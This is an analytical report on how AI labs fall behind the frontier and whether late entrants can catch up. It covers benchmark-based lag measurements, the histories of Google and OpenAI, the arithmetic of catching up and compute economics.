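# How AI labs fall behind the frontier, and whether late entrants can recover

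## What it means to be behind, and how the gap is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best one publicly released to date. A dozen or so companies, known as frontier labs, try to build such models. The frontier moves as better models are released. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best public model when it came out in March 2023. Less than two years later, anyone could download DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored well above GPT-4 on the composite index described below. A lab that stops improving its models therefore falls behind. A lab is behind if what it offers today is roughly what the leader offered some months ago.

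### How a lab makes a model

A lab needs computing power, or compute, to run experiments, train models and serve users. It first pretrains a model to predict the next piece of text or other data in a very large dataset. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly, so the lab shapes its behaviour and skills in post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it according to a score for each attempt. After testing, the lab releases the model through an app or a paid programming interface. Some labs also publish the model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Models released this way are called open-weight, and the rest are closed.

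Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, is a typical case. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Google pretrained it on text, code, images, audio and video from the web, together with licensed material, Google user data and synthetic data. Google then applied reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It based the model on Gemini 3 Flash, which it had based on the larger Gemini 3 Pro. A lab can make several newer or cheaper models this way, but only if it already has a strong large one.

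A generation is a group of models, released within months of each other, that are clearly more capable than the previous group. The early jumps came largely from scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nearly 70 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3. This report calls the years from GPT-3 in 2020 to the GPT-4-class models of 2023 and 2024 the first stage, when developers settled on the basic recipe and the first leaders emerged. A late entrant is a developer that had no frontier model in an early generation, because it started late or fell behind.

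In December 2026 three American companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), hold the top positions. Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok, formerly a product of xAI) are close behind. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed, so comparing open with closed models largely means comparing China with the United States.

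### Points and months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark covers everything a general-purpose model does, and each one no longer separates the best models once they solve nearly all of its tasks. The research group Epoch AI therefore fits a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks and gives each AI model one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

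The gap between a leader and a follower on such a scale can be measured vertically, in points, or horizontally, in months. F(t) is the best score any closed model had reached by day t, and O(t) is the best score any open-weight model had reached by the same day. The gap in points is F(t) − O(t). The lag is t − s, where s is the last day on which F(s) was no higher than O(t). The lag is more intuitive because it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but it depends on the leader's whole history and on what counts as "no higher".

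Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises work by Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, who measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, in points and in time, for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag was four months.

These two numbers look inconsistent. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

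Most of the discrepancy comes from the matching rule. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model that was probably still behind could count as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

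The rest comes from the shape of the frontier, which climbs in steps while the 14-point trend is a straight line. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. Three days earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.60. The 7.75-point gap converts to 6.6 months, which would put Kimi K2.6 level with the frontier of early October 2025. But the closed frontier hardly moved between GPT-5 in August and Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.45 on November 18. No closed model had beaten 151.60 before that release, so the strict lag is a little over five months. If the difference between Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro is too small for the test to detect, the lag is counted from GPT-5.2 instead and falls to about 4.4 months. GPT-5.2 scored only a fraction of a point more than Gemini 3 Pro, and no model clearly passed it until February. If Kimi K2.6 counts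 as matching GPT-5.2 too, the lag is under three months.

The gap between the same two models ranges from under three to almost seven months depending on the measure, and none of these figures is an error. Epoch's four-month figure resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor, and the six-month figure probably better fits the everyday meaning of "caught up".

### The measured lags

Epoch AI also compared Chinese and American models using data from 2023 to December 2025, counting two models as equal if their scores were within one ECI point. Every frontier model in that period was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

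| Follower and leader | Period | What counts as a match | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed | January–May 2026 | ahead in at least 5% of resamples | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed | January–May 2026 | higher estimated score | 6 months |
| Chinese and American | 2023–December 2025 | within one ECI point | 7 months (range 4–14) |

The estimates of four and seven months therefore differ mostly because their methods differ. A one-point tolerance is strict when the confidence range around a single model's score can be ten points wide. The two comparisons also cover different years and slightly different models, since the open-weight group includes American models.

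The longest gap, 14 months, came in the first stage. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. Later gaps were shorter, though some still took a long time to close. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had passed it by the end of Epoch's data. On Epoch's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3 came out.

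The open-weight lag has not shrunk steadily either. Epoch AI had estimated that it averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the four-month lag in early 2026 is slightly longer. The average also hides short-term swings. A follower's lag grows by up to a month every month between releases and drops immediately when it releases a good model, so the lag on any one date is a poor guide to the trend.

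The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is more favorable to the followers than Epoch is, describing the gap between top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring the gap in different units. Scores on a nearly solved benchmark bunch together at the top, so a difference of a few points can look negligible but correspond to many months of work. The report also warns that AI progress has outpaced the evaluations meant to measure it.

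### An index that changes under the models

The other widely quoted measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs its own tests on new models, often before their release. The index is a weighted average on a scale up to 100. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version in use since November 2026 contains nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, which are knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one of the most heavily weighted evaluations, models work through multi-week business projects with thousands of source files. In another, they change the code of open-source projects and score zero on a task if they fail a single blocking check.

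More labs came close to the top of the index in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model scoring above 50 on July 17, up from two in early June. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59), Moonshot's Kimi K3 (57), SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (54), and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (51 each). Anthropic's lead narrowed from four points to one in about five weeks.

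Both counts use the version 4.1 scale, which Artificial Analysis introduced on June 16, so the move from two labs to six is a fair comparison. The threshold of 50 is meaningful only on that scale. A copy of the version 4.0 scores from June 7, on MEO Advisors' leaderboard page *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), shows at least eight labs above 50, including Google, Alibaba, MiniMax and DeepSeek.

A model's score can fall when the tests behind it are revised. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's first Muse Spark model 52 in April, which placed it among the five best models the firm had tested. By July, after the tests had changed, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the same model at 43. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in June that it had replaced three evaluations with harder versions, dropped one on which the best models already scored near the maximum, and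 given more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

| Model | Version 4.0 (January–June 2026) | Version 4.1 (June–September) | Version 4.3 (September–October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 51 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | |
| Muse Spark | 52 | 43 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not yet released | 59 | 47 |

Subtracting a constant does not correct for the change in tests, because the models' scores fell by different amounts. In June, GPT-5.4 lost 6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about four points behind Claude Opus 4.8, then the leader, on June 7 and ten points behind it on June 16. Neither company had released anything in between that affected the comparison. The new tests rewarded agentic work, at which Gemini 3.1 Pro was relatively weak, so Google appeared to fall further behind within days.

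Earlier and later revisions changed scores just as abruptly. When version 4.0 replaced version 3 in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to the news site The Decoder. Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 62 at its launch on September 2, but the firm's later page on the model lists it at 37. A graph that joins scores from different versions of this index is therefore not a valid record of progress.

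ECI scores also shift, though less than those of the Intelligence Index, because Epoch refits ECI as new benchmark results come in. Between two of its published tables, GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.7 and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 152.9 to 150.9. At a rate of 14 points a year, a two-point change equals almost two months of lag.

### What the indices miss

Developers know which public benchmarks outsiders will use and can train towards them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. If so, the true gap is larger than four months. To limit this kind of optimisation, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private, held-out material to 40% of its index in September 2026, and in October it described version 5 as the first with a majority on private datasets.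 These changes reduce the problem for the current ranking but cannot correct older measurements.

A model with a high average score can also be weak at work that customers pay for. In April, Meta's Muse Spark had almost closed the gap on the Intelligence Index. But on one component, a test of real-world professional tasks scored like chess ratings, it reached 1427, against 1676 for GPT-5.4 and 1648 for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. A customer choosing a model for office work would have found Meta further behind than the overall index suggested. The index is also mainly a text test in English, so it doesn't measure how well a Chinese lab serves Chinese users.

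Perhaps the most serious omission when judging a lab's position is models that the public cannot use. Epoch scores only models with enough public benchmark results, and it points out that the leading closed labs do not always release their best models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Released models can also be hard to score. On roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5 handed requests that its safety filters flagged to the older Opus 4.8, so its score partly reflects the older model's performance. A measured lag compares the products that labs release, and the gap between their in-house models may be larger or smaller.

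### Standings in late 2026

The lead changed hands several times in the autumn. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the new version 5 of the Intelligence Index. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, the business news site PYMNTS reported. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on November 17, and a day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on Carbon. Artificial Analysis had announced no new leader by December 1.

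The top models rank similarly on ECI. In June, according to the news site ProPakistani, Epoch listed Claude Fable 5 first with 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160, which gave Anthropic its first lead since June 2024. Epoch's newsletter of November 11 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

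The frontier score rose from 161 to 174 in about five months, more than twice the long-run pace, although refitting may account for a little of the rise. If that pace continued, a follower 8 points behind would be about three months behind, compared with seven on the old trend. It would also have to improve twice as fast as on the old trend to keep the gap at 8 points.

In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Later that month, on version 4.3 of its index, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the overall lead at 53. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 led the open-weight models, and the third-best open-weight model scored 42. Google rose from seventh to first within eight weeks of the early September ranking, but Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index in between.

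## How a lab misses a generation of models

In the autumn of 2026, Google rose from seventh to first, its third return to the top in under two years. Before each return, its newest model was late, weak, or built in a way that rivals had already moved past. OpenAI had a similar experience with coding tools. Neither company lacked money, chips or good researchers, so their histories are probably the best evidence on how a capable lab falls behind.

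Some of the evidence about why labs fall behind comes from people who worked on the models, usually speaking anonymously to reporters. Much of the rest comes from outsiders who explained the outcome once they knew it. Those explanations deserve less weight, since almost any feature of a company can look like the cause of its failure in hindsight.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google researchers published the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 in 2020 and for ChatGPT, which it opened to the public in November 2022. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the familiar account that Google had invented the key technologies but was caught entirely by surprise by ChatGPT.

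A lab can miss a generation of models by scaling up late, but also by releasing late or dividing its resources, as Google did. Its PaLM model of April 2022 had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. But Google had demonstrated a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 without opening it to the general public. Its two AI labs, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, also trained large models separately, which split the company's researchers and chips. In April 2023 Google merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, and the merged lab built Gemini.

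In Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026, Google's PaLM 2-L, from May 2023, was 11 points below GPT-4. Gemini 1.0 Pro narrowed the gap by only two points in December. Google first passed the original GPT-4 in May 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. It may have done so a little sooner with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger model from February 2024, but Epoch has no score for that model. Some of these scores differ by a point or two from those quoted earlier because Epoch had since refitted its index.

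One common explanation for Google's delay is that it was protecting its search business. Mint's *How Google finally leapfrogged rivals with new Gemini rollout* describes investors' fears, after ChatGPT, that chatbots would take traffic from the search engine. Those fears show that Google had something to lose, but not what its executives were afraid of before November 2022. There is somewhat better evidence of caution at DeepMind. Reuters' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* reports that Hassabis worked against some efforts that could have brought in revenue or strengthened Google's position in the AI race, though his allies deny that the business was neglected. Google at least had its own large models to build on, whereas Microsoft and Apple relied for years on models from other companies.

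### A change of method

Google had nearly caught up when the training method changed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fits separate trends to the two kinds of model, with the best conventional models improving by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. The reasoning trend started about 5 points above the conventional one and was 8 points above it by February 2025.

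A lab could gain a lot by switching to reasoning models. DeepSeek released V3, a conventional model, on December 26, 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, 25 days later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, a gain that would have taken more than a year on the old trend.

On September 24, 2024, Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with the highest score any conventional model had reached, but OpenAI's o1-preview, released twelve days earlier, had scored 3 points more. Google's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, arrived in January 2025 and was still 6.5 points behind the full o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead at the end of March. Google had needed a little over six months to adopt the new method, and it led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 passed it. Google did better on user preference: Buntz (2025), in *New Gemini 2.5 Pro model achieves top-tier science and coding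 performance*, reported that in June an updated version led LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

In the same months, OpenAI and Meta both released disappointing large models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, came out in February 2025 and scored 5 points below o1, which was already ten weeks old. OpenAI could withstand this because it was developing both large models and reasoning models. Meta had no reasoning model to rely on when it released Llama 4 Maverick that April, and Maverick scored more than 11 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

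### Google's lead in 2025 and its slip in 2026

| Date | Google's best model | Best rival | Google's position (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L, 114.72 | GPT-4, 126.19 | 11.5 behind |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 116.93 | GPT-4, 126.19 | 9.3 behind |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.17 | GPT-4o, 128.80 | 1.6 behind |
| January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.19 | o1, 142.67 | 6.5 behind |
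| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.63 | o1, 142.67 | 2.0 ahead |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.06 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.29 | 2.8 ahead |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.61 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.22 | 1.6 behind |
| Early August 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.61 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | 7.9 behind |

Gaps of two or three points are within the uncertainty of the scores. The gaps of 2023 and of August 2026 are not.

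When Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, Google employees told Mint that the company had broken down internal silos, streamlined its leadership and consolidated its work on models. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had also returned to a day-to-day role. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared an internal "code red" in response, and that GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

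No Google model outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro for almost six months after its release in February. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash scored slightly lower. Over the same months, the record score rose by 6 points.

Google was furthest behind in coding agents, programs in which a model works through a software task in many steps. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* quotes an April memo in which Brin wrote that Google "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". Brin also required every Gemini engineer to use the company's own agents for complex tasks. Second Thoughts relays a report that several DeepMind engineers threatened to leave if they had to switch from Claude to Google's tools.

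Google's planned fix was Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it announced in May and promised for June but did not release that month. According to Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, people familiar with the matter said Google had abandoned the model. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst estimated that a training run for such a model can cost as much as $400 million. Reuters reported in August that Google had delayed its new flagship by two months because internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over DeepMind from Hassabis that month, gave a milder explanation in an interview at a summit held by the news site The Information. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 è quasi pronto al lancio, cosa sappiamo*, he said Google had taken a small step back to concentrate on its faster, smaller Flash models. Both accounts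 could be true, since a company with a weak large model has a good reason to use its chips for small ones.

Seven people who knew about Gemini's development described deeper causes to Reuters. Two said that a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements between Gemini's many project leaders had left areas such as coding with too few resources. Four said that bureaucracy made Google slower to release models than its rivals. Google declined to comment on these claims, but chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts that the company was short of its own AI chips, which it needs for consumer and business products as well as for training. Second Thoughts estimated that Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. So Google had an enormous supply of chips but too few for its most important work, because its other businesses needed them too. I find this account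 more convincing than the story about search in 2022 because it comes from people who knew about the project, and Pichai confirmed part of it.

The complaints about bureaucracy are harder to judge. In November 2025 insiders attributed Gemini 3 to fewer silos and simpler leadership. Nine months later insiders blamed the slip on quarrelling project leaders and a slow organisation. Google's organisation may have got worse in between, but it seems at least as likely that it was much the same and people described it differently because the results were different.

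Outsiders' explanations had a similar problem. In the spring, Second Thoughts concluded that Google did not seem able to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that rivals would have a very hard time catching those two, though it warned against counting Google out. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in mid-October and Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later. Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index with a score of 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

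According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Carbon was one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Much of that lead came from a test of factual knowledge and hallucination, and Carbon still trailed Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at programming. Before the launch, some employees had told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 performed better on benchmarks than in their own coding work, which Google disputed. Google had caught up on the average without clearly fixing the weakness that had put it behind in the spring, and within about two weeks Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Carbon.

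### How OpenAI lost coding

OpenAI's general models did not fall behind in the same way. They held Epoch's record from April 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro took it in November, and again from December until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But during that time, software developers moved to Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that reads a project's files, edits them and runs tests.

*Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code* (Zeff, 2026) traces OpenAI's early lead in AI coding to the original Codex model and GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant that Codex powered. OpenAI then turned to GPT-4, ChatGPT, multimodal models and general agents, and did not build a dedicated coding product.

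OpenAI also trained its models for the wrong tasks. Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown* reports that OpenAI's researchers trained the first reasoning models to excel at problems from high-school programming competitions, which are short and have a definite answer, whereas building software is longer and messier. Anthropic said in February 2025 that it had focused its reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on "real-world tasks". Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly below o1 on Epoch's general index, so the two models differed mainly in which tasks they did well.

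The team behind OpenAI's new Codex agent had already seen this problem when the company announced the agent in May 2025. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI Codex Team*, two members of the team described training it beyond competitive programming to suit real engineering work. But many developers found the agent slow and clunky, and it fell short of the company's expectations.

OpenAI's leaders also had many other demands on their attention. Altman was relying on ChatGPT for growth, and its user numbers were still climbing, so weak demand for Codex looked temporary. Mint reports that OpenAI was also working on a video generator, consumer devices and chips, while Meta was poaching its staff and its relationship with Microsoft was worsening. The video app, Sora, used scarce compute and flopped. DT Next's *High-wire act* describes a private staff chat, jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality",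 where employees discussed how to build the products that Altman had announced on social media. Fidji Simo, then one of Altman's top deputies, told staff that the company had lost focus by chasing "side quests". Altman wrote that the poor year was "mostly my fault".

These admissions come from people who made the decisions, so they are better evidence than an analyst's opinion. But "we did too many things" is a comfortable admission for an executive, because it suggests that the talent was fine and that dropping a few projects will solve the problem. The training mistake is the more specific explanation and, I think, the more informative one.

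OpenAI's recovery took over a year. It merged its separate coding efforts, changed Codex to work more like Claude Code, and set up a team to check that new models behaved in ways customers found useful. In 2026 it shut down Sora. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked about the change of strategy, and Brockman answered that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

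Codex's usage rose from about 5% of Claude Code's in September 2025 to about 40% in January 2026, according to AllMind's *Inside OpenAI’s Race to Catch Up to Claude Code*, a digest of Zeff's article. By then the two companies' models were almost level on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real bugs in open-source projects. Buntz's comparison gave GPT-5.2 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 80.9%. Codex's usage lagged behind these scores. By July 2026 Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 were tied for first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents with 67 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of interviews with six people who worked on Codex, puts Codex's weekly users at over 5 million in June. In October Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had over 40 million.

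### The arithmetic of delay

Google and OpenAI were not far behind when they began to recover. A lab that starts far behind has a harder problem, because the frontier keeps moving while it tries to catch up.

The example below is a lab that is 20 ECI points behind the frontier and already has some researchers and access to chips. On Epoch's long-run trend of 14 points a year, the frontier gains about 1.17 points a month. The durations are my own illustration.

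| Step | Months | Months so far | Gap if the lab releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 20 points |
| Hire key people and settle the design | 2 | 2 | 22.3 |
| Prepare data and get chips running, side by side | 2 | 4 | 24.7 |
| Pretrain | 3 | 7 | 28.2 |
| Post-train | 1 | 8 | 29.3 |
| Test and release | 1 | 9 | 30.5 |

The new model must score 30.5 points more than the lab's old one to match the leaders on release day. The leaders gain 10.5 points in the same nine months, so the lab has to improve 2.9 times as fast. In general, if the gap is G points, the leaders gain r points a month and the next model takes T months, the lab must gain G + rT points, which is 1 + G/(rT) times the leaders' gain.

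In Epoch's table, xAI gained 16 points in the seven months between the December 2024 version of Grok 2 and Grok 4, about twice the frontier's long-run pace. Even at that speed, it would have gained only about 21 points in nine months.

A lab can still do well without catching up immediately. Suppose a lab about 17 months behind gains 20 points in nine months, only enough to match the frontier as it stood when the lab started. It is now nine months behind. If it gains another 20 points in the next nine months, it ends up within a point of the leaders, 18 months after it began. Two good generations in a row are a more realistic plan than one spectacular one, though the lab has to fund both.

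Delays caused by mistakes widen the gap at the same rate. A two-month delay like Google's adds 2.3 points. Repeating the three-month pretraining run in the table adds 3.5 points, and the lab must also pay for the failed run. Running more of the steps in parallel narrows the gap in the same way. A lab with a strong large model can also skip most of the steps in the table and release improved versions of that model. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash came out 23 days after 3.6 Flash and scored 3 points higher.

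All of this assumes that the frontier keeps to its long-run pace, but between June and November 2026 it moved more than twice as fast. At 28 points a year, the same lab would need to gain 41 points in nine months. The ratio of its gain to the leaders' gain would fall to just under two, because the leaders would also be gaining more. The ratio can therefore make a harder task look easier, so the number of points is safer to plan with.

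Google released Gemini 4 Argon about eight months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to the nine months in the example. In that time, the highest score on Epoch's index rose from about 156 to 169. Google started less than two points behind, so it needed to gain about 15 points to catch up. A lab that started 20 points behind would have needed to gain 33.

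## Compute: how large a shortfall can be made up

A lab that has to improve two or three times as fast as the leaders usually has less compute than they do. Better methods can make up for part of the shortfall, but how much depends on what the lab uses compute for and whether the leaders can adopt the same methods.

### What compute buys

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference (serving users) and research and development (R&D), which covers experiments and training. R&D's share was larger in 2024.

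The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a surprisingly small share of the R&D budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which had disclosed their R&D compute spending before going public in January 2026. It estimates the cost of each final run from the number of arithmetic operations, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

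| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. One video model, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

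Labs spend so much on experiments because a mistake in a large run is expensive. An idea that works on a small model can fail on a bigger one, so researchers test it at several sizes first. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, called such tests essential before a long pretraining run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Labs also use compute to generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

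A follower should be able to skip some of this work, because the leaders have already shown what is possible. It would therefore spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The absolute amounts are more informative. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent $357 million on R&D compute, less than the roughly $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs alone in 2024. A lab with that budget can't make nearly as many attempts as the leader, even if it wastes none of them.

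### The size of the gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The American labs are much closer to one another in compute. Epoch measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
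|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because both companies divide their chips between frontier models and other businesses, and outsiders can't see the split.

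A follower has to increase its compute spending quickly just to stay the same distance behind. Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Effective compute

A lab with fewer chips can try to get more out of each one. The usual way to express this is

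effective compute = physical compute × efficiency,

where efficiency is the amount of capability a lab gets from a unit of compute, relative to some reference lab. If a new method triples the efficiency of both leader and follower, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Only an efficiency gain that the leader does not share will narrow it.

Epoch AI doubts that followers can find enough of these one-sided gains. A compute-poor lab might invent better methods, as DeepSeek did with a more efficient attention mechanism and a new reinforcement learning algorithm. Having little compute may even help, since a failed gamble wastes less compute in a small run than in a huge one. But leaders can test more ideas, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, save more compute the larger the run. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed the Transformer language model, scaling laws and reasoning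 models.

Copying a method takes less compute than inventing it, but leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their models. A follower that learned a leader's method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most promising source of a gain that followers get and leaders don't. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

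Suppose, then, that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and is three times as efficient. Its effective compute is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 of the leader's, which leaves a 3.3-fold shortfall. To turn this into time, we need the rate at which the leader's compute grows. The compute that developers use to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. If S is the shortfall and g the yearly growth factor, the lag in months is

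12 × ln S ÷ ln g = 12 × ln 3.33 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 9.

The follower has the effective compute that the leader had about nine months earlier. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the growth factor, which puts the lag between 8 and 10.5 months.

This calculation overstates the follower's lag a little, because nine months ago the leader had worse methods as well as fewer chips. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT rely on an estimate that better algorithms double effective compute every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year, according to *AI* (2026), a summary of their research by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Combined with fivefold growth in physical compute, the leader's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, so a 3.3-fold shortfall puts the follower only five and a half months behind.

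| Follower's efficiency advantage | Remaining shortfall | Lag if only the leader's compute grows | Lag if shared methods also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10-fold | 17 months | 10 months |
| 2-fold | 5-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold | 9 months | 5.5 months |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | none | 0 | 0 |

The Chinese models' average lag of seven months is in the range expected from a threefold advantage. The agreement may be partly luck, because the tenfold figure compares the total spending of particular companies, while the fivefold growth rate describes the largest training runs. The follower's advantage is also temporary. Once the leader adopts the method behind it, the lag in the example goes back from nine months to 17, so the follower has to keep finding new methods.

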